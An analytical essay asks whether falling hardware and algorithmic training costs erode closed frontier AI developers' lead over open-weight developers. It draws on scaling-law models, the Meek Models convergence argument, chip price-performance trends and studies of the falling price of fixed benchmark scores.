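# Could hardware and algorithmic efficiency gains erode the lead of closed frontier AI developers?

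## The question and the terms needed to judge it

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs used as a standard test, cost about $1,100 in 2017 and $7.43 in 2020, according to Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, the AI Index (2021). The next edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), put the 2021 price at $4.60. (It reports a 223-fold fall since 2017, but its own prices, $1,112.60 and $4.60, give a factor of about 240.) *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a similar case from language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price.

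Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have the strongest AI models, are closed developers. They offer their best models only as a service and do not release the weights, the billions of trained numbers that make up a model. Other companies publish their weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter their models. Falling costs may shrink the commercial lead that closed developers spend so much to keep. They may also weaken the safety argument for staying closed, which is that a company can police a service it runs but cannot recall weights it has published. Withholding a dangerous model achieves less if someone else can cheaply build an equally capable one a year or two later.

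Open developers could reach a given ability sooner without getting closer to the leader, just as a runner can beat last year's time and still finish further behind the winner.

### Cheaper hardware and better methods

Training a model can become cheaper because better or cheaper chips provide more compute per dollar, or because better model designs and training recipes need less compute for the same result. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the second kind of improvement algorithmic progress. An efficiency gain is the factor by which the compute or money needed for a fixed level of performance falls. Gains from the two sources multiply, so if chips halve in price and a new method needs a third of the compute, training costs one-sixth as much.

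Estimates differ on how much of the ImageNet saving came from better chips and how much from better algorithms. Pilz and colleagues report that the chips used for AI doubled in operations per dollar about every two years, a factor of four between 2017 and 2021. They also cite an estimate that the operations needed for 93% accuracy halved every nine months, a factor of about 40 over the same period. Together these give a factor of about 160, most of the observed 240. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the operations needed for the same accuracy halved only every 17 months, a factor of seven. On their figures, much of the fall must come from elsewhere, and they suggest cheaper cloud rental and software that reduces the time chips sit idle. Such factors can have a large effect. In a public contest that Hernandez and Brown describe,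 entrants cut the price of this training task from $2,323 to $12.60 in under a year, far faster than either chips or algorithms were improving.

The distinction between hardware and algorithmic savings matters because they spread differently. Anyone with the money can usually rent a cheaper chip, but a company that finds a better training method can keep it secret.

### What compute is and what it buys

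Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train or run a model, or loosely the hardware that performs them. *Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* defines training compute as the total number of operations in training, and recommends counting the large initial run, called pretraining. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that a common Nvidia data-centre chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak, achieves perhaps a quarter of that in practice, and rents for around $2 an hour. At those rates, a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a size GPT-4 was the first model to exceed, costs about $22 million.

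That sum covers only the final run. Before it, a developer uses experiment compute for trial runs at various sizes, synthetic data, and models that are never released. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. After release, the developer also uses serving compute to answer customers' requests. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of it went to serving customers. So a headline training cost of, say, $20 million usually leaves out most of what the developer spent to produce the model. A follower that already knows what works may be able to avoid much of that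 spending.

Pretraining loss is a model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. The error for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the fragment of text that came next. A model that always gives the correct fragment a one-in-eight chance has a loss of about 2.08, and raising that chance to one in four lowers the loss to about 1.39.

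Scaling laws relate loss to compute. Over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute, loss follows a power law, meaning that each multiplication of compute by a fixed factor also multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. In an invented example, if ten times the compute lowers the loss from 2.00 to 1.80, the next tenfold increase lowers it to 1.62. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by a little less. The 240-fold ImageNet saving is about 2.4 orders of magnitude.

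Effective compute combines hardware, spending and methods in one measure. It is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. For example, 10<sup>25</sup> operations using methods four times as efficient as those of the reference year count as 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018 while methods became 25 times as efficient, a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They rightly called this part of their work more speculative than the rest, because the 25-fold figure comes from image recognition and the largest runs of 2018 were mostly for other tasks.

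Loss is also only a proxy for what people care about. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a measured quantity such as loss, from capability, the problems a model can solve in the world. Performance tends to improve smoothly, while a capability may appear abruptly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from further training after pretraining and from letting a model use more compute while it works out an answer. A developer who can afford to train a model may therefore still lack the money to run it at its best.

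### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of any efficiency gain. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that developers, large and small, can get higher performance from a given budget.

The ImageNet prices record only the access effect. They track catch-up progress, the falling cost of matching an ability that already exists, and don't measure the cost of reaching a new one, which rose over the same years. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which compounds to more than thirtyfold over four years. Citing only one of these trends can make the closed developers look either doomed or unassailable.

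### Who is closed and who is open in December 2026

The leading closed developers are Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5), OpenAI (the GPT-6 series) and Google (Gemini). An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not its data and code are public. The strongest include Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM 5.3, both from China, Mistral Large 4 from France, and Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1 (Amazon, 2026). Alibaba has long published the weights of its Qwen models, but Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that it launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without them, so Alibaba is now a closed developer for its strongest model.

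Few of the companies releasing open models are small. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026). Even at half a byte each, those parameters would fill about 550 gigabytes of memory, so running the model takes a rack of servers. Amazon is very rich but was behind, and Caixin attributes its turn to open weights to the middling results of its earlier closed models and to stiffer competition among open ones. The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed spending $216 million and $141 million, respectively, on research compute over twelve-month periods in 2024 and 2025, according to Denain and Wu.

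These are large sums, but OpenAI's $5 billion for 2024 was 23 and 35 times as large, and the leaders have since increased their spending. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, based on calculations in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). The most important competition is therefore between developers with budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars and those with tens of billions. An efficiency gain can change that competition long before a university lab or a hobbyist can afford a leading model.

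### Four things "advantage" can mean

A closed developer can be ahead in ability, time, or money, or by having something nobody else has. Cheaper training affects each of these leads differently.

The most obvious meaning of "lead" is higher ability, but this is also the hardest to pin down because the gap depends on the test. On Amazon's in-house software engineering tasks, whose data the company keeps out of training, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3% and Ergo scored 65.4%. In Amazon's own runs of DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 75.2%. Someone who looked only at DeepSWE would conclude that closed developers had lost their lead in coding.

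A lead in months is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. Epoch AI put the average since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for general ability. For hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months. The same lag in months can correspond to different gaps in ability, depending on how fast models improve. Eight points in four months is two points a month, so if the whole field improved twice as fast, a four-month lag would correspond to a gap of 16 points.

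An average lead does not show whether one developer alone has a particular ability. The Decoder reported that when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, it at first offered it only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, for safety reasons. Pilz and colleagues expect that when an efficiency gain first makes a new capability possible, only the largest investors will have it until later gains widen access. Even a few months of sole access may matter. A company could, for example, use that time to find and fix security vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them.

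A developer's profit depends only loosely on how capable its models are. Anthropic was at the frontier in 2025 but ran a heavy loss, taking in about $4.5 billion and spending about $9.7 billion, according to figures Epoch AI drew from press reports. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, before staff and other costs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

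Pilz and colleagues describe how a company could keep earning after its lead in ability has shrunk. Customers may find it inconvenient to leave a product built into their other software. In trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, a slightly more capable model may earn most of the reward. But once a model is good enough for a task, further ability can earn little there, and the cheaper supplier wins. The newsletter Interconnects describes both forces at work, with closed models opening up more valuable tasks and open models cutting the price of each task once they can do it. Its later *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-run contest as more a matter of economics than of ability.

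### The order in which to judge the question

The simplest case to start with is a gain that every developer receives in full, because it isolates how cheaper training affects a leader and a follower with unequal budgets. The next step is to measure the actual gains, separately for hardware and algorithms. The last is to ask whether a large developer benefits more from the same idea than a small one. Some methods are scale-dependent innovations, which save a larger factor of compute in big training runs than in small ones, so they could widen the gap while making training cheaper for everyone.

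The observed lag is worth interpreting only after that. A short lag might reflect cheap compute, but it might equally reflect published research, staff who change employers, or distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Methods that closed developers keep secret lengthen the lag. With estimates for all of these, one can work out what a tenfold or hundredfold gain would do to each of the four kinds of advantage. The case for keeping models closed comes last because it depends mainly on how long a dangerous ability stays in few hands, and a company could lose its profits well before that period ends or keep them long after.

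## What an efficiency gain shared by everyone does

The simplest case is a cheaper chip or a better training method that reaches every developer at the same moment. Pilz and colleagues describe this case with two functions. One, f<sub>h</sub>, turns money into compute, and the other, f<sub>a</sub>, turns compute into performance. A developer that spends i dollars therefore gets a model with performance

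p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i)).

For example, if a dollar rents 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, f<sub>h</sub> turns $20 million into 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and f<sub>a</sub> gives the performance of a model trained with that many. Better chips improve f<sub>h</sub>, and better methods improve f<sub>a</sub>. Either one shifts the whole curve of performance against money, which produces both the access effect and the performance effect.

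The basic model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the gains at once, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three assumptions.

### Three developers and Capability X

Pilz and colleagues consider a large investor at the frontier, a secondary actor such as a company with a moderate AI budget, and an individual. A model gains a useful ability, "Capability X", once its performance passes a certain level. They give no figures, so suppose the three can spend $100 million, $1 million and $5,000, and that training a model with X costs $2 billion at first and a hundred times less at each step.

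At the start, nobody can afford X. After one step it costs $20 million, and only the large investor can train it. After two steps it costs $200,000, which the secondary actor can afford, and after three it costs $2,000, which the individual can afford. By then the large investor's $100 million buys 50,000 times the effective compute that X requires. In Heim and Pilz's version, described in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, the large investor has already reached a more advanced Capability Y by the time the secondary actor reaches X.

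Wider access can come without a narrower gap, though the two are often confused. When the price of X falls from $2 billion to $2,000, the large investor outspends the individual 20,000 to one both before and after. Heim and Pilz warn against inferring from such a fall that the leader is losing its lead, because the gains that let smaller groups copy an old ability also help the leader reach new ones sooner.

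Pilz and colleagues show that the leader stays ahead, but not by how much. The size of the gap depends on the slopes of their curves, but they drew the curves for illustration and made no claim about the slopes.

### What happens to the gap in loss

Scaling laws supply a slope. A common form is

L = E + A × C<sup>−a</sup>,

where L is pretraining loss and C is effective compute. E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. A and a are constants that researchers fit to data, and a larger a means that extra compute reduces the loss faster.

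If the follower has compute C and the leader has 10C, the gap between their losses is A × C<sup>−a</sup> × (1 − 10<sup>−a</sup>), because the floor cancels in the subtraction. A shared gain of k multiplies both developers' effective compute by k. The leader still has ten times as much, but the gap in loss shrinks to k<sup>−a</sup> times its previous size. If a is 0.05, that factor is 0.89 for a tenfold gain and 0.79 for a hundredfold gain. If a is 0.15, the factors are 0.71 and 0.50.

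For example, if a = 0.15 and the follower's loss is 1.00 above the floor, the leader's is 0.71 above it, a gap of 0.29. A tenfold efficiency gain lowers the follower's figure to 0.71, where the leader's was, but it also lowers the leader's to 0.50, so the gap shrinks only to 0.21.

Researchers get such exponents by training a series of models with increasing amounts of compute, measuring each one's loss on the same kind of text, and fitting a curve. *The Race to Efficiency* (2025) gives 0.048 as typical of large language models. The scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 have an exponent of 0.057, and the "Chinchilla" laws that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 have one of about 0.155. These exponents are not interchangeable, because they depend on the text and on the floor, and fitting a curve without a floor to data that have one gives a smaller exponent.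 Halving the gap takes a shared gain of about 100 if the exponent a is 0.15, and about a million if it is 0.05.

### The argument that cheap models will converge on the best

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the gap between the leader's models and "meek" models will eventually almost vanish, even if the leader's spending keeps growing exponentially. Meek models are those trained or run on a small, fixed budget.

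In the model, the leader and the meek developer both start with $1,000, enough for about 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Each year, chips provide 1.4 times as much compute per dollar and methods become 2.8 times as efficient, and both developers receive these gains in full. The meek developer's budget stays at $1,000, while the leader's grows 3.57-fold a year. That figure is the growth in compute used for the largest training runs between 2010 and 2022, about fivefold a year, divided by the gain from chips. The meek developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's grows 14-fold. The model calculates loss with the Chinchilla curve, L = 1.7 + 1070 × C<sup>−0.155</sup>.

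At first the leader's extra money widens the gap. But the leader soon gets close to the floor of 1.7 and has little left to gain, while the meek developer keeps improving. With these numbers, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. In year ten, the leader is spending about $340 million on a model and the meek developer is still spending $1,000.

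The wait until the leader's advantage peaks is counted from when the meek budget was last enough to train a leading model. For a budget like that of GPT-2, which cost $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak in the early to mid 2020s. With Kaplan's smaller exponent, the wait is about ten years, which moves the peak to around 2029. The length of the wait doesn't depend on the starting budget, so a developer stuck at GPT-4's 2023 budget would face the widest gap in mid-2026 with the larger exponent and in the early 2030s with Kaplan's. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on the paper, mentions only the more striking possibility, that the leaders' biggest advantages may already have arrived.

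Convergence is faster for people who only want to run a model. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of model someone can run on a fixed budget grows ninefold a year, and that a model ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute to train. Under these assumptions, a fixed budget is soon enough to run the largest model available.

They also looked at real scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The best models priced at 50 cents to $1 per million tokens (word fragments) quickly approached the scores of the best models at any price. This is weak evidence about followers, since a cheap model may come from the leader. When they instead sorted models by parameter count, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

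### Whether a smaller gap in loss means a smaller gap in ability

Gundlach and colleagues give two reasons to think that it does. First, scores on MMLU, the older version of the same test, follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so models whose losses converge also converge in score. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer but still ends. Second, they calculate how much human text an ideal judge would need to decide, with a 5% chance of error, which of two models predicts it better. The amount is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, so it rises from 13 tokens at the peak gap of 0.20 to 220 at the year-twenty gap. But 220 tokens is only a long paragraph, so an ideal judge would still find the difference quickly.

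Some researchers defend loss as a guide to ability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, finds that it correlates remarkably well with how good models seem in use. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what models can do comes from better prediction. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

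Small differences in loss go with large differences in ability, which is a problem for the convergence argument. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, models gained transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, and at about 0.76 they were solving mathematical problems that had long been open. (These losses are lower than the Chinchilla floor of 1.7 because they were measured on different text.) 杨 also reports Pachocki's caution that nobody knows where the floor is, and that close to it a tiny fall in loss could bring a huge jump in ability. If so, the gap in loss becomes small just when each hundredth has the largest effect on ability.

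Models have also become more capable with little change in loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from further training and the shift to reasoning models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, similarly writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

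In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index shows no matching change in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The evaluation group METR suggests that the gap may arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that the sample of code was small.

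### Measures that converge and measures that don't

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), written a year after *Meek Models* by the same team and two colleagues, qualifies the earlier paper's conclusion. It proves that developers whose effective compute grows at different exponential rates will converge on any measure of performance that has an upper limit, because both approach the same limit. If the measure has no limit, they generally converge only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The gap between developers widens every year if performance grows in proportion to log C, and stays constant if it grows in proportion to log log C. Few useful abilities can grow that slowly, since going from 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>40</sup> operations raises log log C by only 0.69.

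However, many measures with a limit, such as accuracy per step, are closely related to measures without one, such as the length of task a model can finish. Suppose every step of a task must succeed, and the follower's model fails at 2% of steps while the leader's fails at 1%. The longest task each can finish half the time is then 34 steps for the follower and 69 for the leader. If both error rates fall tenfold, the difference in accuracy shrinks from one percentage point to a tenth of one, but the longest tasks grow to 346 and 693 steps. Users who check the work after every step will hardly notice which model they are using, but those who want to hand over a whole project will see the leader's advantage grow from 35 steps to 347.

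The table extends the tenfold example by the same reasoning. It gives the factor by which a shared gain of k multiplies the difference between a leader and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. The calculation follows Fogelson and colleagues' simplified account of benchmarks in assuming that the error rate per step is proportional to the loss above the floor. "Nines of reliability" count tenfold reductions in the error rate, so 99.9% is one nine better than 99%.

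| Difference in | a = 0.05, k = 10 | a = 0.05, k = 100 | a = 0.15, k = 10 | a = 0.15, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Nines of reliability | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Longest task at a fixed success rate | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 2.00 |

All three rows describe the same two models, so whether the gap is closing depends on what the ability is used for. I would not treat the last row as a forecast, because the steps in real tasks are not independent and a model can notice and repair its mistakes.

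METR's time horizon is a real measure of this kind. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In METR's earlier trend, the horizon doubled every seven months. Fogelson and colleagues estimated that a developer with a fixed budget would move along that trend at about 55% of the leader's speed, doubling its horizon roughly every 13 months. The gap in horizon would then keep growing, but the gap in success rate on tasks of four minutes, one hour or four hours would widen for a while and then close. *METR Time Horizons* reports a faster recent trend, with a doubling about every three and a half months.

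### Ceilings, thresholds and contests

A performance ceiling helps followers catch up, because the leader no longer benefits from the performance effect while the access effect continues to bring others up to the same level. In chess, a cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion. Software could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and Pilz and colleagues note that further progress there hardly matters. The ceiling may also depend on how a system is used. For example, a voice-controlled device that accepts a fixed set of commands gains nothing from recognising rare words. But a ceiling applies to one task, and the leader can move on to a harder one.

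Some abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, go from absent to present over a small increase in compute, which favours the leader at least for a time. When a shared efficiency gain takes the leader past the threshold for such an ability, only the leader has it, even though its compute advantage hasn't grown. The follower reaches it once efficiency has risen by the ratio between their budgets. At the 3.9-fold yearly gain in *Meek Models*, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would need about 20 months. Progress fast enough to halve that wait would also halve the leader's wait for the next threshold.

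Actual leads have often been shorter than that. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months. These short leads mostly reflect competition among the top developers rather than open developers catching up. In Epoch AI's table, every model that set a new high between March 2025 and March 2026 came from OpenAI or Google.

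In contests, only relative strength counts, so a shared gain may change nothing. Ratings for games such as chess give each player a strength, and a player with twice the opponent's strength wins two games in three. Fogelson and colleagues cite studies of board games in which strength rises as a power of training compute. If that pattern holds, a shared gain multiplies both players' strength by the same factor, and the leader still wins two games in three whether the gain is tenfold or a millionfold. Trading resembles this contest between two improving players. The players' results converge only against a fixed opponent, such as a human champion, where both approach a 100% win rate. The pattern may fail close to perfect play, where there is little left to improve.

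Winner-take-all markets can be even harder on followers. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores best, a tiny lead wins the whole contract, even on a test where all models are converging. An early leader may also keep its customers after losing its advantage in ability, and Pilz and colleagues add that its early profits can pay for economies of scale. Cheaper training alone does not persuade those customers to switch to a follower that later trains an equally good model.

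## Measuring the fall in hardware and running costs

*Meek Models* assumed that the compute chips provide per dollar grows 1.4-fold each year, and that every developer gets chips on the same terms. The growth rate is about right, but the terms vary widely between buyers.

In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* that operations per dollar grew about 41% a year, doubling about every two years. Epoch AI's newest estimate, for 2023 to 2025, is 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Its 90% confidence interval, 36% to 66%, includes the older rate.

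### Operations per dollar and per watt

For the newer estimate, Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by their cost in constant dollars. The result depends on which chips people buy, so it rises unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over most of the spending. Anyone who measured a single year could have concluded that progress had stalled or exploded, but the rate looks steadier over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar in nine years, which also works out at 49% a year.

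Operations per watt matter separately from price because a data centre has a limited electricity supply. If new chips do twice as many operations per watt, a 100-megawatt site can do twice the work without waiting for a new grid connection. An owner short of power rather than money may care more about this figure than price.

### Number formats, memory and links between chips

Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated, from limited data, that switching from ordinary 32-bit numbers to a 16-bit format made for AI speeds up a chip about tenfold. Comparing an old chip's speed at 32 bits with a new chip's speed at 8 bits therefore combines gains from better engineering with gains from lower precision. Epoch AI avoids this by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits, so a chip that can do either 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations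 a second or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones gets the same score for both. But this method leaves out the real savings developers make by learning to work with shorter numbers. Those savings are limited, since going from 16 bits to 4 cuts memory use by at most a factor of four and a number can't be shorter than one bit.

Memory speed, rather than arithmetic, often limits how fast a model can run. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Suppose the weights take up 80 gigabytes and the memory delivers 8,000 gigabytes a second. The chip can then read the weights 100 times a second, so a single user gets at most 100 tokens a second however fast the arithmetic is. Hobbhahn and colleagues found that chips' computing speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and memory speed took about four years to double. Large models have to run on many chips at once,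 so the speed of the links between chips also matters.

Agents, models that work through a task in many steps, make heavy use of memory and the links between machines. An agent's history grows with every step, and the system stores intermediate results to avoid reprocessing the whole history, which reduces computation but fills memory. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, operators have to transfer these results between machines and move some to slower memory.

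No single specification can rank chips for this work. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of a Groq chip that lacks the separate high-speed memory Nvidia's chips rely on, but uses memory on the chip itself to move data roughly 15 times as fast as Nvidia's B200.

### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, rates chips for inference (running a trained model) on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic (Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). Li combined the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) and found that capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

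Both figures are totals, so they include the effect of buying more chips. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, up from about $39 billion a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's sales data. The ratio of the two growth rates is more useful here, and implies that each unit of raw compute could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. If chips also gave 49% more raw compute per dollar, a dollar of hardware bought roughly 2.6 times as much agent work. This calculation is rough because it combines figures for different periods, but it suggests that operations per dollar understate how quickly agents are getting cheaper to run.

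Nvidia claims far larger gains. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that on coding-agent workloads, Nvidia's Vera Rubin system handles up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as its GB300 system, at a 35th of the cost per token. Nvidia measured this itself, and "up to" signals a best case.

The result also depends heavily on how busy the machine is. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two published results for Vera Rubin. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. The busy system spreads its price over 61 times as many tokens, but each user waits five times as long for an answer of the same length. A fair test therefore has to hold each user's speed constant. Artificial Analysis,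 a benchmarking firm, does this by counting how many agents a system can support per megawatt while meeting set targets for speed and response time.

The effect of load also gives companies with many customers an advantage. A laboratory that runs an open model on its own rack for a few researchers pays far more per token than a company that keeps an identical rack fully used. A hosting company that serves an open model to thousands of customers can also achieve the lower cost, so the advantage depends on size rather than on closed development.

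### The price of a fixed level of ability

The price of running a model depends on the chips and methods used, and on how much competition reduces the provider's profit margin. To measure the combined effect, researchers track the lowest price of running any available model that reaches a given test score.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, did this for April 2024 to November 2025. They recovered old token prices from archived web pages and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a test. They used three tests: GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level; a set of competition mathematics problems in the style of the American AIME exam; and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software repairs. They then fitted the equation

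log(price) = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub> × score + b<sub>2</sub> × t,

where t is time in years and the score is on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The term b<sub>2</sub> gives the change in price for models with equal scores. If it is −1.67, for example, the price falls by a factor of e<sup>1.67</sup>, or 5.3, each year.

The table shows the yearly factors, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. The factors cover only the best-value models, so they exclude any model for which an earlier one was both better and cheaper.

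| Test | All best-value models | Open-weight models only | Open-weight models, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues use the open-weight column to separate the causes. Anyone can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it, and a fall in that price should mostly reflect better technology. Prices fall faster across all models, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to shrinking margins. For GPQA Diamond, the 5.3-fold fall is the product of factors of 1.15 from competition, 1.43 from hardware and 3.2 from better algorithms. For mathematics, competition contributes a factor of 2.5, and the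 hardware and algorithm factors are nearly the same as for GPQA Diamond.

The estimate for algorithms is whatever remains after removing the other causes, so it includes better training data and distillation. Replacing the hardware factor of 1.43 with Epoch AI's newer 1.49 lowers the algorithms estimate only to about 3.1. But both hardware figures measure arithmetic operations, so if memory and links improved faster than arithmetic in those years, part of the apparent progress in algorithms was progress in hardware.

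These rates describe what a careful buyer could get. Across all open models, including poor-value ones, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and the interval includes no fall. The interval for SWE-bench Verified also includes no fall, because the sample had only 13 price points.

Epoch AI later found a faster decline over a longer period. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise a study that tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It again fell fastest for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold a year, compared with 7- to 10-fold for games.

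Their best-known example comes from GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question, a 725-fold fall. The typical 13-fold yearly fall would lower the price only about 47-fold in 18 months. The example better fits their finding that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level of performance, at about 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology remove it.

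Closed developers' income from any one ability therefore shrinks quickly. That income does not necessarily go to open developers, since OpenAI made both the expensive and the cheap model in the example. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that open models are less of a threat than they seem because the leading companies' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that open models offered most of the best value on GPQA Diamond at low and middle prices, while closed models mostly held the top scores.

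### Why price is not cost and a token is not a task

The price of using a model can fall faster than the cost of running it. Suppose a model costs $1 to run for some task and its owner charges $3. A year later it costs 50 cents and competition has pushed the price down to 60 cents. The price has fallen fivefold, but the cost has only halved, so a follower running a similar model saves only half. Prices can also be below cost. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall may be a subsidy to users. A shortage of chips would have the opposite effect, keeping prices high while costs fell. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

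Another common mistake is to compare prices per token and ignore how many tokens a model uses. Reasoning models write long chains of working before they answer, and agents use even more tokens. Koparkar cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, showing that agent workloads use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. If the price per token falls tenfold but a new model needs 100 times as many tokens, using it costs ten times as much. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this mistake by counting the cost of running the whole test. They say this is one reason their estimates are far below those of an earlier Epoch AI study of token prices, which found that prices fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year.

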